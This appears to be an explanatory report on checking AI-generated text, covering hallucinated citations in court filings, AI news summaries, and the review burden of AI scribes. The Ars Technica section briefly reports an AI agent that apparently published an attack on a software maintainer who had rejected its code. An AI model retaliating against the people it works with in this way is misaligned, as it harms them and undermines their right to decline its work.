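On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. The case concerned Prince Global Holdings and fell under Chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which deals with foreign insolvencies. The motion contained invented or incorrect citations and misquoted legal authorities. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that it also misquoted the Code.

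Sullivan & Cromwell told the court that it maintained comprehensive policies and training requirements on AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review process missed the errors before filing. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

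On 18 April, nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologise and attached a schedule of the errors. The firm had also rechecked all its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Hoodline's *Wall Street Law Giant Eats Crow In Manhattan Court* (2026) reports that the firm then filed a corrected motion.

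The correction was thorough. The court received an itemised list instead of a silently improved document, and the firm looked for related errors that nobody had complained about. But the delay was risky because the motion sought provisional relief and relief *ex parte*, meaning a court can act before hearing from the other side. When a judge does that, the opponent can check the filing only after the ruling, so the firm's own gate matters more than it does for an ordinary brief.

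### Why two layers can fail together

The training and policies should have led whoever used the AI to look up each authority before citing it in the draft. The standard review should have caught anything they missed. Different errors need different checks, and Hicks matches them roughly as follows.

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation in a database |
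| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Invented citations are the easiest of these errors to catch, and automated tools can now do much of the checking. When an invented citation gets through two layers of review at a well-resourced firm, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up, not that two people did and both made a mistake.

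A second check adds less protection when people skip both checks for the same reason. Suppose each check catches every invented case when someone performs it, but people skip each one for one filing in ten. If they skip the checks independently, one filing in 100 goes out unchecked. If emergency deadlines make them skip both together every time, one filing in ten goes out unchecked, the same as with a single check.

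The first layer can also weaken the second, because a reviewer who knows that firm policy requires the drafter to verify citations may reasonably concentrate on the argument. Before generative AI, a complete citation was decent evidence that someone had at least seen the case, and a review process designed then may still rely on that. It is unclear how far either explanation applies to Sullivan & Cromwell, but the same kind of failure has occurred in other cases despite a large team.

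The number of names on a brief is a poor measure of how many people checked it. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, many attorneys helped prepare a brief with an invented case. The drafter, a partner with 11 years' experience, had used ChatGPT, according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the side that filed defective AI citations had lawyers from three firms, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas.

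Boies Schiller Flexner's check was more independent because the firm didn't share Sullivan & Cromwell's filing deadline and had an incentive to find mistakes. A firm could imitate this by assigning one person to try to disprove the citations, working from a list without the drafter's notes. That person would also need the authority to stop the filing.

### A certificate at the door and 21 days to repair

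Rule 11 includes both a gate and a correction system. A lawyer must certify a brief to file it, and has 21 days after a challenge to withdraw or correct it.

Lawyers who correct only some of the errors in a filing may still have to pay the other side's fees. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which the defendant identified problems and the plaintiff did not withdraw or properly correct all of them. The plaintiff's lawyers blamed others, claiming for example that a law clerk had filed an earlier version by mistake. On 31 March, the court ordered the lawyers and their firms to pay the defendant's reasonable fees for finding the fabricated citations and seeking sanctions.

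Rule 11's 21-day correction period could weaken checks before filing if firms submitted unchecked briefs, waited for complaints and withdrew whatever the opponent objected to. But a judge who finds the error first doesn't have to offer the 21 days. The judge can also rule during that period, so a correction that satisfies Rule 11 can still come too late to influence the decision.

According to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, the American Bar Association's position in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 is that lawyers have a duty to understand AI's capabilities and limits and to verify its output independently before relying on it. The duty to understand is harder to meet. *From Process to Evidence* observes that citation checking is a defined task with adequate tools, but the evidence lawyers would need to understand what these systems can and can't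 do doesn't yet exist.

*Commit or Abstain?* lists several newer rules meant to make the certificate more specific. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, and its state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, whoever signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. New York judges can adopt a model rule under which filing a document certifies that the signer has reviewed it. The rule also applies to people without lawyers.

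Courts also impose such gates on individuals after they have filed bad citations. In late 2025, Charlotin recorded one order requiring a lawyer to certify the validity of future citations and another requiring counsel to read the cited authorities and file a certificate within 30 days. A federal appeals court required a self-represented litigant to verify future citations under penalty of perjury. Because these orders target people who have already made such errors, they probably stop more errors per check than a rule for everyone would.

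A certification requirement can't prevent a lawyer from signing without reading the cited cases. Pfefferkorn predicts that some lawyers will certify that they understand AI's unreliability and then file briefs containing AI errors anyway. A certificate is most useful if it names a task the lawyer might otherwise forget. The Texas wording does this better than a general promise of accuracy, because a lawyer who remembers to look up the cases may not think to check the quotations and holdings.

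### What finding and admitting an error is worth

Correction after release depends on someone checking the output, and courts have begun to treat this as part of the opposing lawyer's job. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court imposed a $10,000 sanction for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications. The ABA Journal reports that courts have since used stronger language about lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake cases.

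Lawyers who notice false citations can recover large sums. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. That money is *k* in the cost formula, the cost of a correction. At that *k*, a $500 citation check that caught 90% of such errors would pay for itself if more than about 1.4% of briefs contained one, even if the errors did no other harm. The average *k* must be much lower, however, because this attorney's misconduct was prolonged and the judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case.

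The lawyer who made the error can usually correct it more easily than anyone else, because they know which passages came from the AI. Courts therefore have a practical reason to reward candour, and many do. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reports on 23 cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers. In many of them, judges noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty.

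Penalties in different cases are hard to compare, since candid lawyers may also have made smaller mistakes. *An v. Archblock* is more useful because the judge explained what candour would have changed. A self-represented man asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to make the other side hand over evidence, and his motion cited false authorities. If he had been forthright, the court would have been inclined to deny the motion without prejudice, leaving him free to try again. Instead, he insisted that some of the quotations were paraphrases and that the principles were sound. The court denied the motion with prejudice, according to Midpage's *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025).

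In *Jordan*, lead counsel maintained that the brief contained only one false citation, but the plaintiffs found 14 places where cited cases did not support the claims. The court imposed $59,500 in sanctions. It considered the most serious misconduct to be what the attorneys did after they had time to discover and disclose the full extent of the errors.

Accepting responsibility can help a lawyer who had little time to check a filing. In November 2026, a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over a brief that cited AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

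Reducing the penalty for lawyers who admit their errors encourages correction, but it should not remove the penalty entirely. If an apology were always enough to avoid a penalty, a busy lawyer could save time by skipping the check and apologising on the rare occasions when someone noticed an error. A modest fine for the error and a much larger one for concealing it would encourage lawyers both to check their filings and to admit mistakes.

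### A repair that removed only the quotation marks

*Leiske v. Kidd*, another Delaware Chancery case, shows that a prompt correction can leave most of an error in place. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, who had also decided *An v. Archblock*, set out the sequence of events in her July 2026 order (Will, 2026).

The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in it. The next day, the lawyers admitted using generative AI to revise the text, said that nobody had verified the citations, and filed a corrected brief. The new version removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

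The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

Removing the quotation marks made the remaining error harder to catch, because it turned a false quotation into a false paraphrase. Anyone can disprove a quotation by searching the opinion for the words, and a program can do it in seconds, but a reader has to understand the case to know that a paraphrase is false. Although the corrected brief had far fewer fabricated quotations, its account of the law was hardly more reliable.

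On 29 January, after the defendants had told the court which errors remained, counsel complained that the defendants should have discussed them privately first. He insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. Will replied in July that there is nothing to negotiate when an attorney submits false citations to a court.

The judge had decided the underlying dispute on 2 February, 11 days after the brief was filed, and the plaintiffs won that round. A 21-day correction period would still have been running. She knew about the problem before she ruled only because the defendants responded quickly.

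The July order required the signing lawyer to explain how he used the AI, how anyone checked the citations, and why the false propositions stayed in the corrected brief. It also called for the AI policies of the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. Will stressed that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, much less to an AI program.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) lists facts that had emerged by Will's final opinion on 13 November: the signer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, was leading a pilot of the search tool he had used, and had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He evidently knew far more about AI than most lawyers, so a lack of training is an unconvincing explanation. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton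 & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

Other corrections have had similar problems. Folsom's *Bogus AI Generated Case Citations* quotes a May 2026 sanctions order in which a federal judge reviewed the sources cited in both a lawyer's filing and the notice correcting it. The judge found unsupported propositions and quotations that did not appear in the sources. A correction is a new document that others will rely on, so it needs its own gate. Lawyers write corrections under pressure, often within a day and from a list of defects supplied by someone else, and can easily fix the listed items without rereading the cases.

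### When the error is the judge's

A brief with a false citation has to get past a judge before it affects anyone's rights, but no such check follows a court order, which people may have to obey as soon as the court issues it.

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-generated errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case with false quotations and misreported outcomes. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law in an order that referred to the wrong parties and allegations. In October, the judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked about them. An intern had used ChatGPT for the New Jersey opinion, and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the Mississippi order. In both cases, the draft went onto the court's docket before the judge's office had completed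 its usual review.

The drafts bypassed review, so more careful reading by reviewers would not have helped. Neals put the office's oral rule on generative AI into writing. Wingate addressed the bypass more directly by requiring a second law clerk to review each draft independently and staff to attach printed copies of the cited cases to the final version. The printed copies help because a skipped review leaves no trace in the text, but staff can easily see when the copies are missing.

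Outside the United States, it can be hard to establish whether AI was involved. In December 2025, a Scottish employment tribunal issued a ruling in *Peggie v. Fife Health* with two false quotations, and commentators suspected AI. The tribunal corrected the ruling and attributed the problem to correspondence between the judge and a colleague. Charlotin lists the case as alleged AI use and remarks that the explanation raises more questions than it answers. The correction could not show whether the tribunal had relied on the false quotations, which mattered more to the parties than where they came from.

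## Newsroom cases: publishing first and checking first

A news editor can delete a wrong sentence within seconds of hearing about it, whereas a judge has to withdraw a faulty order formally. This encourages publishing AI-written text first and fixing it later, as some large publishers have done. Others have a person check every AI-written line before publication.

### Bloomberg's removable summaries

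In January 2025, Bloomberg News began adding AI-written summaries to its articles. *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) describes them as a carousel of "takeaways" at the top of most stories. According to The Washington Times (2025), Bloomberg said its journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication, and could remove any that fell short of its standards. As described, the policy combined an optional check before release with correction afterward.

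By late March, Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen summaries, according to a New York Times report that Price (2025) quotes in *NY Times*. In one case, the article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary wrongly said that the United Steelworkers opposed a mill owner's plans.

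Bloomberg's staff disputed the claim of full control and told Darcy they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors. If they were right, Bloomberg was relying almost entirely on correcting errors after publication.

Correction suits these summaries in some ways. Readers lose little when one is removed, because the full article is still there, and anyone who compares the two can see the mistake. But Bloomberg promoted the summaries as a way to save time and decide which stories to read in depth. Readers who stop at the summary are the most likely to be misled and the least likely to return and see that it has been removed.

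A quick check by the reporter would probably have been worth its cost. Suppose one summary in 100 contains a consequential error, and a one-minute check costs $1 and catches 90% of these errors. By the formula for adding a gate to a correction system, the check is worth its cost if a published error costs more than about $111, even after Bloomberg corrects it. A wrong tariff date on a financial news service could easily cost more than that. The check wouldn't have to delay the news, because Bloomberg could publish the article immediately and add the summary a minute later.

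### Why 36 corrections are not an error rate

Bloomberg told the New York Times that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. The 36 corrections are not enough to confirm or refute this. As with the count of court cases, calculating an error rate also requires the total number of outputs and the share of errors that come to light. Neither number is public for Bloomberg, so these hypothetical values show how much the error rate depends on them.

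| Summaries published | Error rate if Bloomberg corrected every error | If it corrected half | If it corrected one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 36,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

If 1% of summaries were faulty and Bloomberg's roughly 36 corrections covered all of them, it had published about 3,600 summaries. If it had published 36,000, 360 would have been faulty, and about 324 of those would have stayed online uncorrected. The 99% claim is therefore compatible with a system that corrects every error and with one that misses nine in ten.

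The two figures may not count the same thing. Bloomberg removed one tariff summary because it lacked attribution, which breaks an editorial standard but isn't necessarily a factual error. The count of corrections also varies by source. The Washington Times found at least 20 removed summaries through a Google search in the same week that the New York Times reported at least three dozen corrections.

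The chance that someone notices an error presumably varies widely between stories. Thousands of people with money at stake read an article about new tariffs, and some of them will complain about an error. A summary of a minor company's results may have few readers beyond the reporter, who has moved on to the next story.

A random sample would show how often published summaries fall short. If someone compared 1,000 of them with their articles and found 10 that fell short, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Bloomberg said its subject-matter experts already evaluated summaries to improve the model, so it had people who could make this comparison.

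### Politico's two tools

Politico, a US political news company, released AI-generated text through two products. Live Summaries appeared on its homepage during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report Builder let subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for people who follow policy professionally, generate reports from the company's archive. The journalists' union argued that both products broke its contract with the company, which required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering and 60 days' notice of new tools that would materially affect jobs.

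An arbitrator agreed with the union in November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico posted the live summaries without human editing and outside its normal publishing system. He also found that they contained factual errors and lacked context, and that Politico did not correct them. A newsroom that skips the gate before publication still needs someone responsible for reading what has gone out.

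MediaPost's *AI Fail* gives a slightly different account, in which editors controlled the live tool but it updated so quickly that they could barely keep up. This difference matters less than it seems, because editors who receive summaries faster than they can read them have only nominal control, and the summaries either wait or go out unread.

Nobody in the newsroom reviewed Report Builder's output. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). He said he would not publish some of its output as articles, but argued that the newsroom's standards didn't apply to it. The company compared the tool to a search engine and labelled it a beta test.

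The comparison is weak because a search engine returns the original articles, while Report Builder returned new text. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reports that Report Builder referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Politico itself had broken the news of that decision. When a staff member asked what the nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild" was lobbying for, the tool described a campaign on data privacy. This trick question is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests went wrong, but it shows that the tool would build a report on a false premise.

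Correction is also harder when a tool writes a new report for each reader. Politico's product team fixed the *Roe* error after the newsroom flagged it, which helped later users but could not correct a report that a lobbyist had already downloaded and passed to a client. No one at Politico would normally read that report, so the company depended on subscribers to notice mistakes, even though they paid for the service because they needed the information. A person could have checked each report before release, but the tool was meant to deliver reports instantly.

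In 2026, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. The arbitrator's ruling is useful evidence of where checks were missing but much weaker evidence of how often the tools were wrong, because an arbitrator deciding a contract dispute has no reason to estimate an error rate, and NewsGuild represents the winning side.

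### Apple's alerts under other publishers' names

Bloomberg and Politico could remove their own text, but publishers could not correct Apple's summaries of their news alerts. The iPhone's software condensed several notifications from one app into a single line, shown with that app's name and logo. In December 2024, the BBC complained that one such line contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a US health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this.

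The BBC's journalists had checked their alerts before sending them, but Apple's software then summarised them, and no editor at either company saw the result. The BBC could not edit the summary or remove it from people's phones. It could send another alert, but the software might summarise that one too. Readers who spotted the error would naturally blame the BBC, so complaints went to the BBC, which could only forward them to Apple.

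Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint. Because each phone generated its own text, withdrawing them altogether was the only correction that could work reliably. The suspension prevented new errors but did nothing for people who had read a false alert and never opened the app.

### Two hundred stories a day in Norway

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each one. According to Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

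In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. If each rejection leads to another attempt, 200 accepted suggestions take about 240 attempts. The rejection rate shows how much the program filters out before journalists see it, but it isn't an error rate, since some rejected suggestions may have been fine and some accepted ones faulty.

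At VG, people examine only the headlines the program accepts. This reverses Deming's two-stage inspection, in which the expensive test examines only what the cheap test rejects. VG's order makes sense for headlines because a wrong rejection probably just means another attempt, and a person can still catch a wrong acceptance. Under Deming's order, no person would check the headlines the program wrongly accepted.

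VG also has less to check than its number of stories suggests. People write the articles, and the AI adds short pieces of text around them, so the amount to check can't grow faster than the number of articles. Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* points out that human review is in tension with the main attraction of AI, which is scale. VG avoids this problem by keeping the AI's contribution small. Report Builder had no such limit, because it could write a new 500-word report whenever a subscriber asked.

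Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, lets AI write a short version of each finished story but not the story itself. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does. The paper's development editor guesses that one in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it leaves out what the reporter thinks is the main point. Reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, so that would mean about two fixes a day. The editor says that hallucinations almost never occur and that, as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in a short version.

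Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in Røros, uses AI more widely, including to summarise documents, rework press releases and draft stories. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, reports that the models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums of money, and drew conclusions more confidently than the sources allowed. When asked to summarise some meeting minutes, the models several times got the substance roughly right but invented quotations, although the minutes contained none.

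Adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. Fjell-Ljom also runs its models on its own computer, so they change only when the paper decides to change them, which removes one reason for the error rate to shift without warning. But Vold concedes that the paper has not yet built a fixed set of tests to rerun after each change, so it can't easily tell whether a new model makes more mistakes.

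### Is checking cheap for whoever did the reporting?

Trattner argues that the effort a check takes depends mostly on how close the checker is to the original work. A reporter who has just finished a story knows what a correct summary would contain, while anyone else has to read the story or even repeat some of the reporting. The development editor at Bergens Tidende estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write the summary by hand.

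The argument is plausible, and it explains why people in the same newsroom group can hold different opinions about AI. A specialist at Schibsted Media, which owns VG and Bergens Tidende, told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common" in AI text in general. The Bergens Tidende editor was talking about summaries of text that the reporter had just written. Trattner says he can't tell how much of the difference comes from the easier task and how much from the better-informed checker.

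The evidence is thin, however. The times are one editor's estimates for one short task. Trattner discloses that Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre he directs, and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom. None of the three organisations had measured the resources its checks required.

The estimates don't give a catch rate either. A review of a few seconds could mean that a reporter who knows the story confirmed a good summary, or that the reporter approved it without reading it. Bergens Tidende's clean record covers only the mistakes the paper knows about, and Bloomberg's 36 corrections have the same limitation. Bergens Tidende's record is more reassuring because two people read each summary before publication, but how much more depends on how carefully they read.

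Knowing the story might even make some errors harder to notice. A reporter who remembers that the mayor opposed the plan at first and supported it later may read an ambiguous sentence the right way without noticing that others won't. An editor who doesn't know the story is therefore a useful second reader. To test Trattner's claim, a newsroom could give the same flawed summaries to the reporters who wrote the stories and to colleagues who hadn't read them, then compare how long each group took and which errors it caught.

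The claim also applies only if the reporter learned the material firsthand. A reporter who attended the meeting in Røros would notice an odd quotation at once, but one who used AI to avoid reading the minutes would have to read them after all to check the summary. The more of the reporting AI does, the less the reporter knows and the longer a proper check takes.

### Gates that failed

At Ars Technica, a technology news site, the person closest to the story introduced the error. On Friday 13 February 2026, the site published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of software. He had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. The article included several quotations that he never wrote and attributed them to his blog.

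Benj Edwards, one of two reporters named on the story, took full responsibility. Harrison Dupré reports Edwards's explanation in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He was working from bed with a fever and tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase that he took for Shambaugh's words. Shambaugh adds a likely cause in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had set up his blog to block AI programs, so the chatbot may have invented quotations from a page it couldn't read.

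Edwards had reported the story, but he used an AI tool to copy the quotations, so he could vouch for them no better than a stranger could. He also covered AI for a living and knew its weaknesses, much like the Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Edwards said his co-author had no role in the error. A second name on a story, like a long list of names on a brief, doesn't mean that someone else has checked the work.

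Ars Technica prohibits AI-generated material unless it is clearly labelled and included for demonstration (*Editor's Note*, 2026). But a ban does not give editors a check to perform, and an editor who believes the copy contains no AI text has less reason to look for invented quotations than one who knows it might. A rule requiring someone to find every quotation in its source before publication would have worked whether or not the reporter followed the ban.

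Shambaugh himself spotted the false quotations. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the article's removal two days after publication, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site pulled it on Friday, the day it was published. The Friday removal is more likely, because a reader's comment on Shambaugh's blog quotes an Ars Technica staff member who announced it that afternoon. The false quotations were therefore probably on the site for hours, but readers did not learn what had been wrong until the editor's note appeared on Sunday.

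Two older cases failed at different points in the process.

| Publisher | Who was meant to check | Who found the errors | How long they stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, 2022–23 | A staff editor | Reporters at another site | Up to about two months |
| Chicago Sun-Times, May 2025 | The freelance writer and the company that supplied the section | Readers | About two days before the public noticed |
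| Ars Technica, February 2026 | The reporter | The man it misquoted | Hours |

The technology site CNET began publishing AI-written guides to personal finance in November 2022. Editors were supposed to review each one. In January 2023, the news site Futurism pointed out basic mistakes, including a claim that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. The editor could have caught this error with simple arithmetic, using only the figures in the guide.

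CNET then audited all 77 articles and issued corrections on 41 of them, so about 53% had passed human review with something CNET later thought worth correcting. Many of the corrections were minor, but this is one of the few newsroom cases where the share of articles corrected can be calculated. If CNET had corrected only what Futurism found, human review would have looked far more effective. The models were also much weaker than today's, so the figure is better evidence about the reviewers than about what AI now gets wrong.

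In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer supplement that nobody in its newsroom had checked. The supplement came from King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. A freelance writer had used AI to compile its reading list and hadn't checked the result. Ten of the 15 books did not exist, although most of the listed authors were real. Looking up the titles would have taken a few minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same list, so one missed check put the same errors in two papers, and neither could retrieve its printed copies.

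Each party could assume that another had done the checking, as may have happened with Sullivan & Cromwell's brief. But the newspaper publishes under its own name, and its decision to print is the last gate before the text reaches readers.

Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports a more recent failure at The Daily Beast, a US news site. The site experimented with AI-written "cheats", which are 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite guardrails. Length alone therefore can't explain Bergens Tidende's good record with short versions. A 150-word text is quick to read, but readers can spot a false statement in it only if they know the facts or look them up.

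Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, notes that the New York Times also published an invented quotation, presenting an AI summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as his own words. Fjell-Ljom found the same fault in its drafts before publication. Invented quotations may be the easiest of the errors in these cases to stop automatically. The text search that exposes a false quotation in a brief would also have exposed those at Ars Technica, if the program had the text of the blog.

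### A label that review removes

European law now gives publishers a reason to have a person check AI text. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This requirement doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

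Like California's rule for messages to patients, the exemption sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. The added condition about responsibility changes little for a newspaper, which is normally responsible for everything it publishes.

CNET's process would probably have qualified for the exemption, because an editor reviewed each article and the company took responsibility for it. More than half of the articles still needed correction. Such a publisher could omit the label from the same articles whose arithmetic a suspicious reader might have checked. The Sun-Times supplement would have been harder to exempt, because the paper held editorial responsibility but its newsroom had not reviewed it. The publisher would have had to rely on a check by the supplier.

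A publisher may also keep the AI label after a review. Bloomberg said it was transparent about when it had used AI. Readers who know that a machine wrote the takeaways have some reason to compare them with the article, but a phone alert appears without the article beside it.

### Which mistakes become known

Known cases over-represent embarrassing errors at closely watched outlets. Ars Technica's false quotations lasted only hours because the man it misquoted was already following the coverage and had a blog that many people were reading that week. If a local paper had invented a quotation from someone who never saw the article, the error might still be online. *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* (Silvola, 2026) reports that Håvard Wannebo, one of two AI mentors who visited 60 Norwegian newsrooms, acknowledges having seen serious cases there.

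Tobitt's list for the trade publication Press Gazette is a useful record of such mishaps, but it covers only the main known examples, with a request for readers to send in others. It also mixes different kinds of failure. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT for editing against its rules, which is a breach of policy whether or not the articles contained errors. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match.

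Successful gates leave much less of a record, since there is usually no story to write when an editor rejects a false quotation. Fjell-Ljom's account is useful largely because few newsrooms volunteer such accounts. Counting scandals would therefore make checking before publication look worse than it is. Corrections after publication are public and each one looks like a failure, so an outlet that searches hard for its own mistakes can appear less accurate than one that never looks for them.

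The errors on record are also skewed toward those that are newsworthy and easy to prove, such as an invented book. A summary that leaves out the most important point is rarely news, although this is one of the usual faults at Bergens Tidende. Readers who see only the summary can't notice the omission, and the reporter can catch it only by checking the summary before moving on to the next story.

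## What checking costs in time and attention

The Norwegian newsrooms had not measured how much time and attention their checks took. Hospitals and software companies have better records, because their systems log when someone opens a draft, changes it and approves it.

Review can delay outputs, take up experts' time, and tire the experts so that they pay less attention. One of these effects can be large while another is small. In the 2018 dictation study, physicians signed notes a median of 23 hours after the transcriptionist had finished. Reading a note takes minutes, so nearly all of that delay was waiting. A doctor who approves 30 notes in ten minutes causes little delay and does little work, but probably isn't paying much attention to any of them.

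| Cost | What it is | What can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Time from finished draft to release | Timestamps on the draft and the release |
| Expert work | Minutes spent reading, checking and editing | Activity logs or direct observation, with a comparison group that has no AI drafts |
| Lost attention | A fall in the catch rate as reviewing goes on | Planted errors, early and late in a session and over months |

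Waiting time and expert work count towards *c*, the cost of a review. Lost attention lowers the catch rate *s*, and an organisation that tracks only hours and salaries won't notice that drop. Reviewers can say in interviews that they feel overloaded, but not how many more errors they miss as a result.

### What AI scribes save

In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. They used logs from the record systems to measure how each clinician's time changed after receiving the scribe, relative to colleagues over the same months. The times below are per eight hours of scheduled appointments, and an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

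| Clinicians with a scribe | Documentation | After-hours work | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −16.0 minutes | −3.1 minutes* | +0.49 |
| Those who used it in at least half their visits | −27.3 minutes | −5.5 minutes* | +1.02 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 minutes | −19.7 minutes | +1.94 |
| Surgical specialists | −7.0 minutes | −5.1 minutes* | +0.37* |

For the whole group, documentation time fell by about 10% and total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%. The extra visits brought in about $167 a month per clinician. Only about a third of the clinicians used the scribe in at least half their visits.

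These savings already subtract any time the clinicians spent checking the notes. The logs don't separate time spent writing from time spent reading the scribe's text, so they can't show how long the checking took. They also make careless review look efficient, because a clinician who signs a note without reading it saves more time than one who reads it.

The time saved by an AI scribe leaves little room for extra checking. Eight hours of half-hour appointments is 16 visits, so a saving of 16 minutes comes to one minute per visit. Another minute of review on every note would use up the whole saving. The saving per AI-drafted note is somewhat larger, since many of the visits didn't involve the scribe.

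Total time fell by less than documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used some of the saved time for other work, such as reviewing notes for accuracy, but they didn't measure this. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance. At four of the five systems, the clinicians had chosen to use a scribe. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months, so the study can't show whether clinicians check less after a year.

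Earlier studies had linked AI scribes to a large fall in burnout. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author, says the minutes saved are unlikely to explain the whole fall, according to RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026). Clinicians may find it less tiring to correct a draft than to compose one, or they may value looking at the patient instead of the screen, and a time log would not show either benefit.

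### Drafts that nobody sends

A tool that drafts replies to patients can create reading that didn't exist before, whereas a scribe drafts a note that the clinician would have to write anyway. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, studied the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages got no reply. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the model's instructions had raised use from 12% to 20%.

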